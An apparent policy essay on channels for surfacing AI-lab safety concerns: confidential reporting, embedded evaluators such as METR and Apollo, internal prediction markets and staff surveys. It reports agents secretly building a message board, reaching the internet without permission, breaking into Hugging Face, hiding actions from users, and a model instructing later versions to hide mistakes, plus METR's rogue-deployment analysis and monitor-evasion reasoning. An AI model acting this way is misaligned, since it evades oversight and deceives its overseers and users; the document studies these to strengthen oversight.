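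Aviation has used confidential reporting for half a century. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain after misunderstanding the same kind of instruction. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to report such mistakes confidentially to NASA, which passes on the lessons.

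NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System because pilots would not report their own mistakes to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend their licences. NASA's analysts may phone the person who filed a report for details. They then remove anything that identifies the person and return the part of the form with the name on it as proof that they reported. If a pilot reports an accidental violation within ten days, the FAA generally won't penalise them for it. This protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.

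NASA has received more than two million reports. They show that people will admit their own errors in large numbers when the recipient can't punish them, and will keep doing so when they see their reports lead to warnings. The reports don't establish how many lives the system has saved, partly because regulators also made airlines install alarms that warn of approaching ground, which probably prevented many crashes like the one in Virginia. The reports can't even show how common a given mistake is, because people choose what to report.

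Labs could copy much of this without a new law. A company can promise not to discipline anyone who promptly reports their own honest mistake in handling information, and OpenAI already says it is very forgiving of such mistakes. A written promise with a time limit would be more reassuring, particularly to someone in the position Wang describes. Labs could also share warnings stripped of names and trade secrets. For example, if agents at one company have built themselves a message board, other labs would benefit from knowing about it.

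### Comparing the designs

Someone who isn't sure that a problem is real may be better off talking to an ombudsperson, a neutral employee outside the management chain who listens in confidence and explains the options. The tester with the odd logs might only want to know whether the pattern matters, without accusing anyone. An ombudsperson can also notice when four people on different teams raise the same worry, and tell leaders without naming them. However, ombudspersons usually can't investigate or order anyone to act. They also work for the company, though telling them about a problem may not count as telling the company.

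Outside recipients of staff concerns are more independent than internal ones but have less information. AIWI's Third Opinion service lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing anything confidential. An insider might learn this way whether a kind of test is reliable, but not whether a particular model genuinely passed it. A lab could solve this by hiring an outside expert bound by its confidentiality rules and letting staff show that expert anything. The expert would need a fixed-term contract that executives cannot end early, or the lab could replace them after an unwelcome finding.

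A guaranteed reply takes the least effort to introduce. It also addresses the belief that speaking up changes nothing, which Milliken and colleagues found to be one reason employees stay silent. OpenAI could extend its two-day and 30-day deadlines to safety concerns. The reply should state what was decided, by whom and why, because a form letter would confirm the employee's suspicion that nobody had read the report.

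A direct channel to the directors is the most useful of these designs when executives already know about a danger. A confidential listener or a prompt reply would have done little for the two OpenAI employees who warned about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face attack, because the executives answered them but put speed first. If the employees had been able to send the same e-mail to the board's safety committee, the directors could at least have asked what the monitoring would cost and how long it would take.

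A board committee could read the safety reports itself, perhaps with an internal auditor's help, and would see them before anyone in management had decided which ones mattered. The usual objection is that directors would receive too many complaints, but companies that use NAVEX's system typically receive about 1.6 reports per 100 employees each year, so a lab with 5,000 staff might expect about 80. Many of these would concern pay or colleagues and could still go to Compliance.

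## Outside evaluators with access inside the labs

Even if directors received every staff report directly, they would learn only about problems that an employee had noticed and dared to report. Outside evaluators can look for problems themselves, but until recently labs mostly asked them to test a model shortly before its release.

### What a test before release misses

OpenAI has given outsiders early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged for outside teams to use their own methods to test long independent work, deception, laboratory planning and hacking, among other things. These tests help with dangers that begin when the public gets a model, such as customers using it to attack computer systems.

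METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) compares pre-release tests to crash tests, which suit a product that mainly endangers the people who use it. A powerful model can do harm before it has any customers. Someone could steal it from the lab's servers, an employee could misuse it, or the model could sabotage research while staff rely on it. It can also misbehave during training, as OpenAI's agents did in May 2026. METR wants labs to keep testing before release but also to test earlier, at the latest before most employees start using a model.

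Evaluators can also learn little from a finished model about how it came to behave as it does. A model that does well on a test of good behaviour may be well behaved, or its training may have taught it to pass that kind of test, and it is hard to tell which (Cotra 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). An embedded evaluator could examine the training data, compare versions of the model saved during training (checkpoints), read the alerts from automated monitors and ask engineers why they dismissed them. An evaluator embedded at OpenAI in late May might have heard about the agents' message board from the team that had just seen it.

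Labs also use models internally that are more advanced than the ones they sell. METR's November study of Anthropic included three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October, The Indian Express reports. Anthropic had published an estimate that its progress was 1.7 times as fast as before, and METR's figure of 1.9 was higher because it included the newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in both numbers. But thezvi argues that the internal models show a lasting change of pace, which an evaluator who tested only the public models could not have distinguished from a single jump in ability.

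### The first trial at four companies

METR tried a broader kind of assessment in early 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public facts METR could publish, but they had no right to approve the public report, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

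METR examined whether AI agents working inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It considered what agents could do (means), whether they might try (motive), and whether safeguards would stop them (opportunity). It concluded that in February and March, agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could withstand a serious effort to shut it down. It expected this to change substantially within months.

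Part of the evidence on motive was METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against a user's intention.

| Where METR found the incidents | Number |
|---|---|
| Its own tests of models that the companies shared | 18 |
| Anthropic's published system cards (documents describing its models) | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies in the trial, anonymously | 2 |

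In 25 cases the agent went beyond its task and tried to hide something, and in five it took steps that could have fooled even a user who looked more closely. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, so METR judged that routine monitoring could have caught every case if someone had applied it. OpenAI had not applied it to the tests where the July attack took place.

Anthropic may have published more than the other companies, so its large number of incidents doesn't mean that its models behave worst. METR also can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or withheld. The four companies privately contributed only two incidents, which is surprisingly few given that their staff use agents every day. They may have had few others to report, but METR had no way to check.

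METR published its report on 19 May, a week after OpenAI's agents began leaving one another messages, but it had stopped collecting evidence in mid-March and so could not have known about them. Its general warning was right but not specific enough for OpenAI's staff to know where to look. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) favours repeating such company-wide assessments periodically instead of assessing one model at each release. That would help with slow trends, but a problem that develops in six weeks can begin and end between two assessments. An evaluator who is always at the company has a better chance of catching it.

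METR acknowledges that any company could withdraw from the trial without METR telling anyone, so readers would not know if a fifth lab had joined and then left after reading an unflattering private report. METR also acknowledges that, partly to keep good relationships with the companies, it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. One reader commented below the summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

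### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face attack, Dario Amodei pledged to let embedded evaluators into Anthropic. Sam Altman soon promised the same at OpenAI, with "employee-like access" to internal systems. On 29 September, those two companies, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to CNBC (2026). The accord is one page long, and a company could satisfy that wording with an ordinary audit, which is considerably less than Altman had promised.

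Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outsiders could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. They also worried that evaluators might take what they learned to competitors. METR's rules address some of these concerns by sorting information into six levels of confidentiality and letting only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, which they discuss under a codename (METR, 2026). But the labs have some reason to worry. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

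### The agreements at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* adds that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, and that METR may publicly question these redactions without revealing the redacted material.

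METR is at the highest of three levels. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. At this level, SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval, again subject to redactions they can challenge.

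OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, the same week that California's attorney general sued it over what he called a loss of control. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do. Apollo Research will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run so far, and then probably test its monitoring again. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment evaluations. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish what it learns.

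| Clause | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Most internal systems, with a few exclusions | Material chosen for each assessment, such as checkpoints, code, training data and monitoring records |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information | Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone not approved in advance |
| People and duration | Six people, no end date reported | Apollo: six people for four months |
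| Funding | Donations, plus free use of models | The same for METR, unclear for the others |
| Publication | METR needs no approval | Apollo will publish two reports |
| Redaction | Narrow categories, which METR can dispute publicly | Confidential information, including evidence; Apollo can explain the effect on its conclusions |
| Findings to the board | No duty reported | No duty reported |

The biggest practical difference is in how evaluators can talk to staff. If the tester with the odd logs works at Anthropic, they can show the logs to someone from METR much as they would to a colleague. At OpenAI, unless the company has already approved the tester as a contact, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive discussion with them. A tester who wants to keep a manager from finding out will probably not write to Apollo, especially after OpenAI dismissed two researchers who believe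 they lost their jobs because of their contact with evaluators.

Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read Slack, the company's messaging system. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. This level of access is reasonable for a first attempt, but it falls short of the employee-like access Altman had promised, since almost all employees can read their company's messages.

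Another rule lets Apollo publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule has some merit, since Sutskever's 2023 memo relied heavily on unchecked second-hand accounts and a similar rule would have forced somebody to check them. But the rule also lets OpenAI keep an accurate statement out of a report whenever no document supports it, which is most likely when the statement is about a manager's spoken decision. Apollo can still report that OpenAI declined to confirm an employee's account, which is better than nothing, but readers won't know whether the account concerned a serious danger or a trivial one.

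Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of organisations and the work they will do, but thinks the terms fall well short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI presents the terms as part of its commitments under the White House accord, and he notes that OpenAI didn't mention the pledge. He hopes the company will use this phase as a step towards fuller access.

### Testing one claim

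Apollo will assess four claims about subversion by OpenAI's models, by which Apollo means covertly working against their developers' intentions. The claims are that training did not give the models an incentive for subversion, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that the models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

Under its principles for reporting on these claims, Apollo will describe its methods, give a conclusion and list its limitations, including the questions it could not assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable. This helps with the problem Cotra describes of companies rarely making structured claims about safety that outsiders could confirm or refute. It doesn't solve another problem she describes, the lack of settled methods for measuring whether a model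 might try to undermine human control.

The third claim, that no model has attempted subversion during internal use, is an example of how this could work. A single confirmed attempt would refute it, but somebody first has to define what counts as one. OpenAI reportedly found that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, left later versions of itself instructions to hide mistakes from users. If a model did this during internal use, a critic would call it subversion, and a defender might reply that the model was deceiving users and not its developers. Apollo should settle the definition before it reads the records, so that neither side can adjust it to suit the result.

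Supporting the claim is much harder. Suppose, using invented numbers, that OpenAI's staff had used the models in 2 million sessions, and that Apollo read 3,000 of them at random and found no attempts. If 0.1% of all sessions contained an attempt, Apollo would have had a 5% chance of seeing none (0.999^3000). It could therefore be reasonably confident that the rate was not much above 0.1%, but a rate of 0.1% would mean 2,000 sessions with an attempt.

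An automated monitor that reads every session can provide stronger evidence if Apollo knows what share of attempts it catches. Apollo could measure this by staging some attempts. If the monitor catches 90%, and each miss is independent, the chance that it would miss both of two real attempts is 1%. It would then be very reassuring if the monitor raised no genuine alert in 2 million sessions.

However, a monitor's misses are unlikely to be independent. A monitor that can't recognise one type of attempt will miss every attempt of that type. The third claim therefore depends on the fourth, because a monitor's clean record means little if a model can plan subversion without any visible sign in its reasoning.

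Apollo will leave some questions unassessed, because it will see only selected models and OpenAI can restrict access for security or technical reasons or to protect its intellectual property. An honest conclusion might be that Apollo found no attempts in the logs of three models from June to November and could not examine a fourth. Knowing about the unexamined model could be most useful to a director, because OpenAI has only its own staff's word about it.

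### Money, numbers and scope

Anthropic chose Accenture, one of its business partners, as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work. The two firms announced a partnership in December 2025 and run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Several evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with a lab they assess. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that evaluators are supposed to be independent of the developer, for example by holding no shares in it and receiving no funding from it. Accenture doesn't meet the funding condition, because Anthropic pays it directly for the work.

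Anthropic replies that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation, that the work is too urgent to wait, and that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. This explains why it pays an evaluator, but not why it chose one that is also its partner. Faculty may still do excellent technical work, but if it finds nothing wrong, outsiders will have good reason to give that finding less weight than the same finding from METR.

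OpenAI has a similar problem with Goodfire, which it reportedly considered buying for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly refused because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

METR accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier labs, but it uses large amounts of free computing from the labs. Independent funding doesn't remove the pressure to stay welcome at the labs. The September pledges have probably weakened that pressure, because journalists would notice if Anthropic sent METR's six employees home.

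There are also too few evaluators. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC, and is now working inside two labs. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that evaluators are struggling with the pace of development and the cost of computing. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* notes that Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the examiners regulators place in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that banks get whole teams of examiners and that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.

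Krell is right that six people can't inspect everything, and they could miss a rare problem if they chose at random, as in the sampling example. They can instead start with the alerts that staff dismissed and the decisions that managers made in a hurry, where a problem is more likely. METR can also hire, since it recently raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. The harder problem is recruiting, because the labs want to employ the same people.

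The bank comparison has another weakness, because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators and decide what they may examine, while a bank does neither with its examiners. At OpenAI, METR sets its own priorities, but only within one RL run and the access the company has agreed to, so this first assessment wouldn't cover a worrying pattern in a smaller run. A team with four months and a specific question is more likely to finish than one that can look anywhere. But the scope should depend on where the danger is, and an evaluator who is new to the company doesn't know that yet. A sensible compromise would be to let evaluators spend perhaps a fifth of their time on anything they choose.

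### Who learns from the findings

The new agreements have produced little so far. As of 23 November, METR's publications list included no report from its employee-level access at Anthropic, and Apollo's four months at OpenAI can't end before mid-March 2027. Two earlier projects with deep access produced findings in the autumn.

From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. They found several new weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected the safeguards in use, though the researchers haven't verified this. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* says that the company received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The researchers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. A detailed public report might have helped attackers,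 so some secrecy was justified. OpenAI's engineers were the main audience, and they apparently learned things they hadn't discovered themselves.

METR's study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research was mainly useful to the public. METR spent 11 weeks on it and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how it analysed the test scores, and fell to 1.4 when it included other labs' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It gave very little weight to informal polls in which employees said the newest model made them up to 12 times as fast.

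Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, responded that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He had already seen the data, so he probably learned little from METR's estimate. For people outside the company, the estimate was the first independent one. METR also put pressure on Anthropic by publishing it together with its review of the August risk report.

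According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepted that Anthropic's redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what drives the acceleration would worsen the risks that concern METR. His argument is plausible, but it also serves Anthropic's commercial interest in keeping that information from competitors.

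McCandlish describes this study as separate from the embedded evaluators' work, and its terms let Anthropic redact anything that wasn't already public. The October agreement is stricter, but CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes the permitted redactions as covering "areas such as" customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture, so it is unclear whether Anthropic could again remove the reasons for the acceleration. METR's first report under the new terms should settle this.

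In these two cases, outsiders told engineers about technical faults and told the public about a trend that at least one leader already recognised. There is no public evidence that either report changed what a board of directors believed. Yet an embedded evaluator could help directors most, because they can't criticise as freely as the public, don't know the systems as well as the engineers, and get much of their information from executives.

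The usual reason for redaction is to protect trade secrets, but a company can show those to its own directors. A board could therefore receive METR's full report when the public gets the shortened one, and judge whether the public version left out anything important. Anthropic or OpenAI would only have to tell its evaluators to send the full report to the board's safety committee on the day they send it to management, and to meet the committee without executives present, as internal auditors do. Neither company would have to negotiate a new right of publication.

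None of the reported terms lets an evaluator stop a training run or a release. This is a serious gap if executives already know about a danger and have decided to accept it. But an evaluator with a veto would share the blame if a release it had approved went wrong, so it might be reluctant to look for faults in that release afterward. A veto would also give executives a stronger reason to choose an agreeable evaluator.

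A board could give evaluators' findings some force without giving evaluators a veto. It could decide in advance to pause the affected work until the directors meet if an evaluator reports that one of the company's safety claims has failed. The directors could still let the work continue, but they would have to read the evidence first and put their names to the decision.

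## Internal prediction markets and anonymous staff surveys

A lab can survey hundreds of its staff anonymously, asking each for the probability of a particular problem. Leaders then see how much informed people disagree, which managers' summaries usually leave out. METR's six evaluators at Anthropic can also ask employees what worries them, but only a few at a time.

### How separate estimates become one number

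Suppose a lab asks ten people how likely outside testers are to get dangerous biological advice from a new model within a month of its release. Nine who have seen only the test scores answer 5%. The tenth, who has read some unusual logs, answers 60%. The average is 10.5% and the median is 5%, so either figure would largely hide the tenth answer. A leader who saw all ten answers would want to know what the tenth person had noticed.

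In a prediction market, people bet on whether an event will happen, usually with play money. A contract pays one token if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 0.05 tokens amounts to a forecast of about 5%. Some markets match buyers with sellers. Others use an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade and raises the price as people buy. Under a widely used rule devised by the economist Robin Hanson, raising the price from p to q costs b × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) tokens. The organiser chooses b, and a larger b means it takes more tokens to move the price.

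With b at 100, the tenth person would pay about 87 tokens to move the price from 5% to 60%. They would profit by 249 tokens if the event happened and lose the 87 if it didn't. If they believe the probability is 60%, they expect to gain about 115 tokens (0.6 × 249 − 0.4 × 87), so they have a reason to bet that much. One person can therefore move a market price much further than an average. With only 50 tokens, however, they could raise the price only to about 42%.

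The other nine can bet against them and, if they stay convinced and have enough tokens, push the price back to 5%. They would lose tokens if they were wrong, and over many questions people who are often wrong tend to run out of tokens or lose interest. But on a single question a confident majority can still set the final price, and no one could tell from it that anyone had disagreed. For a board deciding on one release, the list of ten answers may be more useful than the price.

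### Markets at Google, Ford and Koch

In *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2013), Cowgill and Zitzewitz studied three of the largest company prediction markets they knew of, including those at Google and Koch Industries, which makes fuels, chemicals and building materials. Cowgill had helped create Google's market as an employee, so he was partly assessing his own work.

| | Google | Ford | Koch |
|---|---|---|---|
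| Period studied | 2005–2007 | 2010 | 2008–2013 |
| Questions | 270 | 149 | 1,345 |
| Traders | 1,465 | 902 | 57 |
| Who could bet | All employees | Staff in relevant departments | Hand-picked experts |
| Main subjects | Company goals, outside news | Weekly car sales, new features | Economy, commodity prices, politics |
| Reward | Raffle worth $10,000 a quarter | Raffle for $100 gift cards | Publicity for the best traders |
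| Squared error compared with experts | 27% lower | 26% lower | 8–9% lower |

The last row compares the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, a measure that counts large misses heavily. Ford's result is the most impressive because the market beat the official sales forecasts that the company used to plan production. But it rests on 78 forecasts, and an advantage that large would arise by chance about 10% of the time. The results at Google and Koch are very unlikely to be chance, but their markets were compared with weaker benchmarks. Neither company had official forecasts on these questions, so Cowgill and Zitzewitz used the ranges and thresholds that experts had chosen when helping to write the questions. Some of those experts may have spent only a few minutes choosing them.

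Traders in Google's internal prediction market were too optimistic, most of all about projects finishing on time. Other things being equal, contracts on punctual completion were priced about 24 percentage points above their eventual value. People working on a project and their friends tended to bet on its success, and new employees were more optimistic than others. Traders were also more optimistic the day after Google's share price rose. Experienced and successful traders bet against these errors, which had mostly disappeared by the end of the period studied.

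A lab should expect the same problem, because many of its safety questions concern its own staff's work. A team that built a safeguard will probably overestimate it, and a lab that hires quickly will have many newcomers.

Ford's market on new features did worst. Traders bet on whether focus groups would like ideas such as a vacuum cleaner built into the car, and they badly overrated the ideas that employees disagreed about. Ford changed the format after two weeks, so nobody knows whether the traders would have learned. AI lab employees may be similarly poor at guessing what strangers will do with a model.

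### Ten colleagues in one room

*Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) examined how information spread through Google's offices and found that people who sat within a few feet of each other made strongly correlated bets. The company's records of office moves make it less likely that this happened simply because similar people sat together. Google (2008) reported on its blog that the correlation began shortly after people became neighbours, and that the bets of nearby colleagues predicted a person's trades better than anything else the researchers tried.

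People who work together tend to make similar errors, so ten answers from one room contain much less information than ten answers from ten teams. If the errors of ten people have a correlation of 0.5, averaging their estimates helps only as much as averaging about two independent ones (10/(1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 1.8). A lab should put its questions to people across teams and offices, and report the answers by team where it can do so without identifying anyone. Relying on volunteers may not produce a broad enough mix. Cowgill and colleagues note in the published version of their paper that Google's traders were disproportionately engineers and other quantitative staff.

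### Why managers lost interest

Google and Ford both acted on the results of their internal markets. Google had failed for six quarters in a row to hire a senior executive, and traders expected it to fail again. A leader joked about the traders' pessimism at a company meeting, and the company changed its plans and filled the post that quarter. Ford said that it had dropped a built-in vacuum and a bicycle carrier because of trading in its features market. Cowgill and Zitzewitz hoped to test how markets affect decisions by randomly choosing which of Google's goals got one, but there were too few goals to detect an effect of realistic size.

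Google's first prediction market, Prophit, closed in 2011. Its creators had wanted to turn it into a public product, but American gambling law stood in the way. Dan Schwarz, an engineer who later started a second market, Gleangen, describes both in his 2024 essay *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google*. By his account, about 15,000 employees had bet on Gleangen by late 2022, but few managers would give it resources. The people who forecast Google's need for computers mostly accepted that a market would be more accurate. But accuracy was not their top priority, because hundreds of people used the forecasts and wanted them to be easy to explain and adjust.

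Other managers objected to the spread of information itself. Schwarz had earlier built a prototype to forecast safety measures at Waymo, the self-driving car company that grew out of Google. A vice-president told him that it would help divisions share those measures, but that his own division wanted to restrict that sharing.

Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior managers closed or limited a market after it forecast trouble with a project. One of the projects became a well-known debacle, which Cowgill and Zitzewitz could not name. The managers may already have known about the problems and not wanted the rest of the staff to hear. They may also have preferred that nobody could measure a failing project until it was over. In either case, better forecasts would not have helped. A lab's board could make such closures harder by owning the market or survey itself, so that executives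 would need the directors' consent to end it.

### What Anthropic asked its researchers

An Anthropic employee announced at a conference in 2024 that the company had launched an internal prediction market with a "focus on decision-makers", but Schwarz wrote that it was not yet clear whether the market would be useful. More is publicly known about the company's staff surveys, one of which decided a safety question in February 2026.

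In that survey, 16 technical staff judged whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do an entry-level researcher's job, because most of Anthropic's tests had become too easy for the model. On one programming task, Opus 4.6 used experimental tools to make code run 427 times faster, well above the 300-fold gain that Anthropic equates with 40 hours of expert work.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, the main question in the staff survey was whether the model had a more than 50% chance of becoming a "drop-in replacement" for a junior researcher with three months of improvements to its tools. Earlier surveys had concentrated on heavy users, whose work may be unusually easy to automate, so this one included other staff.

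| First answer | Staff |
|---|---|
| Unlikely within three months | 11 |
| Likely within three months | 3 |
| Already possible | 2 |

After Anthropic contacted the last five, it reported the result as 0 of 16. The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive then decided to release the model without the next level of safeguards. Anthropic had not set in advance how many worried answers would change the decision. It said only that if a model had crossed the threshold, it would expect many staff, across most fields of work, to say yes.

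Anthropic had a fair reason to query the five answers, because some of them contradicted the same person's other answers, such as a rating that the model was unlikely to manage a week-long task even with human help. But some of the 11 reassuring answers may have rested on a misreading too, and Anthropic doesn't report checking those. It would have been fairer to send everybody's reasons, without names, to all 16 respondents and let each of them answer again. Forecasters have used this approach, known as the Delphi method, since the 1950s.

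The lowest option in the survey, "below 50%", was so broad that the average probability from the first answers of the 16 people could have been anywhere from 22% to 66%, assuming the two who said "already possible" meant 100%. METR suggested adding an option such as "below 1%" or letting people write any percentage. It also suggested recording how long each person had used the model.

thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thought Anthropic was right to release the model but that its process was breaking down and might well give the wrong answer for a later one. That seems fair. A survey is a reasonable source when the tests have stopped working, but this one was too small and too coarse to carry most of the argument.

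Anthropic repeated the survey in April for a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview (*System Card*, 2026). One of 18 participants thought the company already had a replacement for a junior researcher, compared with two of 16 in the initial answers about Opus 4.6. The stronger model is very unlikely to be worse at the job, so the difference probably comes from who answered and how they read the question.

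In 2022 Schwarz and the leaders of Google's language-model teams ran a staff forecasting contest on technical milestones and on when the models would appear in Google's products. ChatGPT came out six months into the contest and surprised senior managers much more than it did the employees who worked with such models. The contest had not warned the managers because its questions covered Google's plans but not its competitors'. A lab that asks staff only when a model will be ready could similarly miss what they know about the danger.

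### Rare disasters, shares and leaks

Prediction markets give employees little incentive to correct estimates for unlikely catastrophes. Suppose the price of "this model will contribute to a mass-casualty attack" is 1%, and an employee has good reason to think the probability is 3%. Under the trading rule above, their expected profit from moving the price to 3% would be about 1.3 tokens, compared with 115 in the first example. They would also have to wait years for the result, and the tokens would hardly matter after a real disaster. A single outcome could not show whether 1% or 3% was the better estimate.

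Staff also own part of the company. Investors were ready to spend about $6 billion on shares from Anthropic's current and former employees, who chose to sell less than that, according to the brokerage site Webull, citing Axios. A gift card is a weak incentive next to such a stake if an employee thinks a pessimistic forecast might delay a product. Most people would probably answer honestly, but those who keep their shares may sincerely expect things to go well, and some of the most worried have already left. A lab could ask former employees the same questions, and their answers would at least show how much this selection matters.

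Leaked forecasts can harm a lab. A headline that its own staff saw a 20% chance of a serious incident would embarrass it, and after an incident a plaintiff could use the same number to argue that the leaders knew of the risk. At a listed company, forecasts can also be inside information. Google avoided markets on the goals most relevant to its share price, such as advertising revenue. Intelligize's *Easy Prediction for 2026* describes a Google engineer whom American authorities charged in May with using confidential company data to bet on outside prediction markets. If every employee could see an internal market's prices, more people would be tempted to do the same. These are good reasons to restrict who sees the results, but if a lab followed a lawyer's advice not to ask staff at all, its board would know no more than before.

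Anonymity is hard to keep in small groups. Anthropic was able to write to the five worried respondents, so whoever ran the survey knew who they were. Averages can also reveal individual answers. If a team of six reports an average risk of 10%, and the average falls to 4% after one person leaves and the other five give the same answers as before, anyone can work out that the person who left said 40% (6 × 10 − 5 × 4). An outside firm could hold the individual answers, pass questions back to respondents without naming them, and combine results from teams that are too small to report separately.

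### Questions that settle

Many of these problems shrink if a lab asks about less severe events that would happen sooner. On 1 June 2026, OpenAI could have asked its staff whether the company would discover by the end of August that an agent had reached the internet without permission. The team that had seen this happen in late May would have known the answer, and could have moved the forecast without writing a report or accusing anyone. Leaders would not have learned about the message board from the forecast alone, but a jump from 2% to 60% would have given them a reason to ask why.

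A conditional question links a forecast to a decision. For example, a lab could ask staff, "If we release by March, will we report a serious incident by June?" The lab asks the same question about a later release and compares the answers. If it doesn't release by March, it refunds bets on the first question. The lab should define "serious incident" beforehand, preferably as something the law obliges it to report, because its executives could otherwise decide the outcome of the bets by calling an incident minor.

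The comparison can mislead when the lab's choice depends on facts the traders don't have yet. In this invented example, the lab releases by March only if its final tests go well.

| Final tests | Probability | What the lab does | Chance of an incident by June | Chance if it released by March regardless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 70% | Releases by March | 5% | 5% |
| Bad | 30% | Waits | 10% | 30% |

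Well-informed traders would put the risk at 5% for an early release and 10% for a late one. A leader might conclude that waiting doubles the risk, although after bad tests, waiting cuts it from 30% to 10%. The lab can avoid most of this error by sharing the test results with every forecaster and asking for new forecasts just before it decides.

Leaders can also use resolved questions to correct for optimism. If staff put an average probability of 10% on each of 40 unrelated problems and eight of them happen, the estimates were probably too low. Eight or more would happen only about 4% of the time if 10% were right. Leaders could then reasonably treat the next 10% estimate as closer to 20%, at least for problems of the same kind.

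## The staff appeals of 2026: what changes when leaders already know the risk

Staff surveys, audits and outside evaluations help most when a lab's leaders lack information. Between July and November 2026, employees of the leading labs made a series of appeals that contained few new facts. They wanted more time to make AI safe, and many of the leaders they addressed had already said publicly that AI could cause a catastrophe.

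### From a joint letter to calls for a halt

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published a letter, Pacing the Frontier (2026). They asked the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development. These would let companies and countries slow down together if AI began advancing faster than people could understand or control. The signatories didn't ask any lab to slow down yet, and wrote that competition discourages each company from doing so alone.

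Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed the letter. Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI responded that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future", according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. Google told reporters only that it was committed to developing AI safely, according to Metz and Ghaffary's *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Employees were joining executives, rather than revolting against them, to ask the government for something that neither group could provide.

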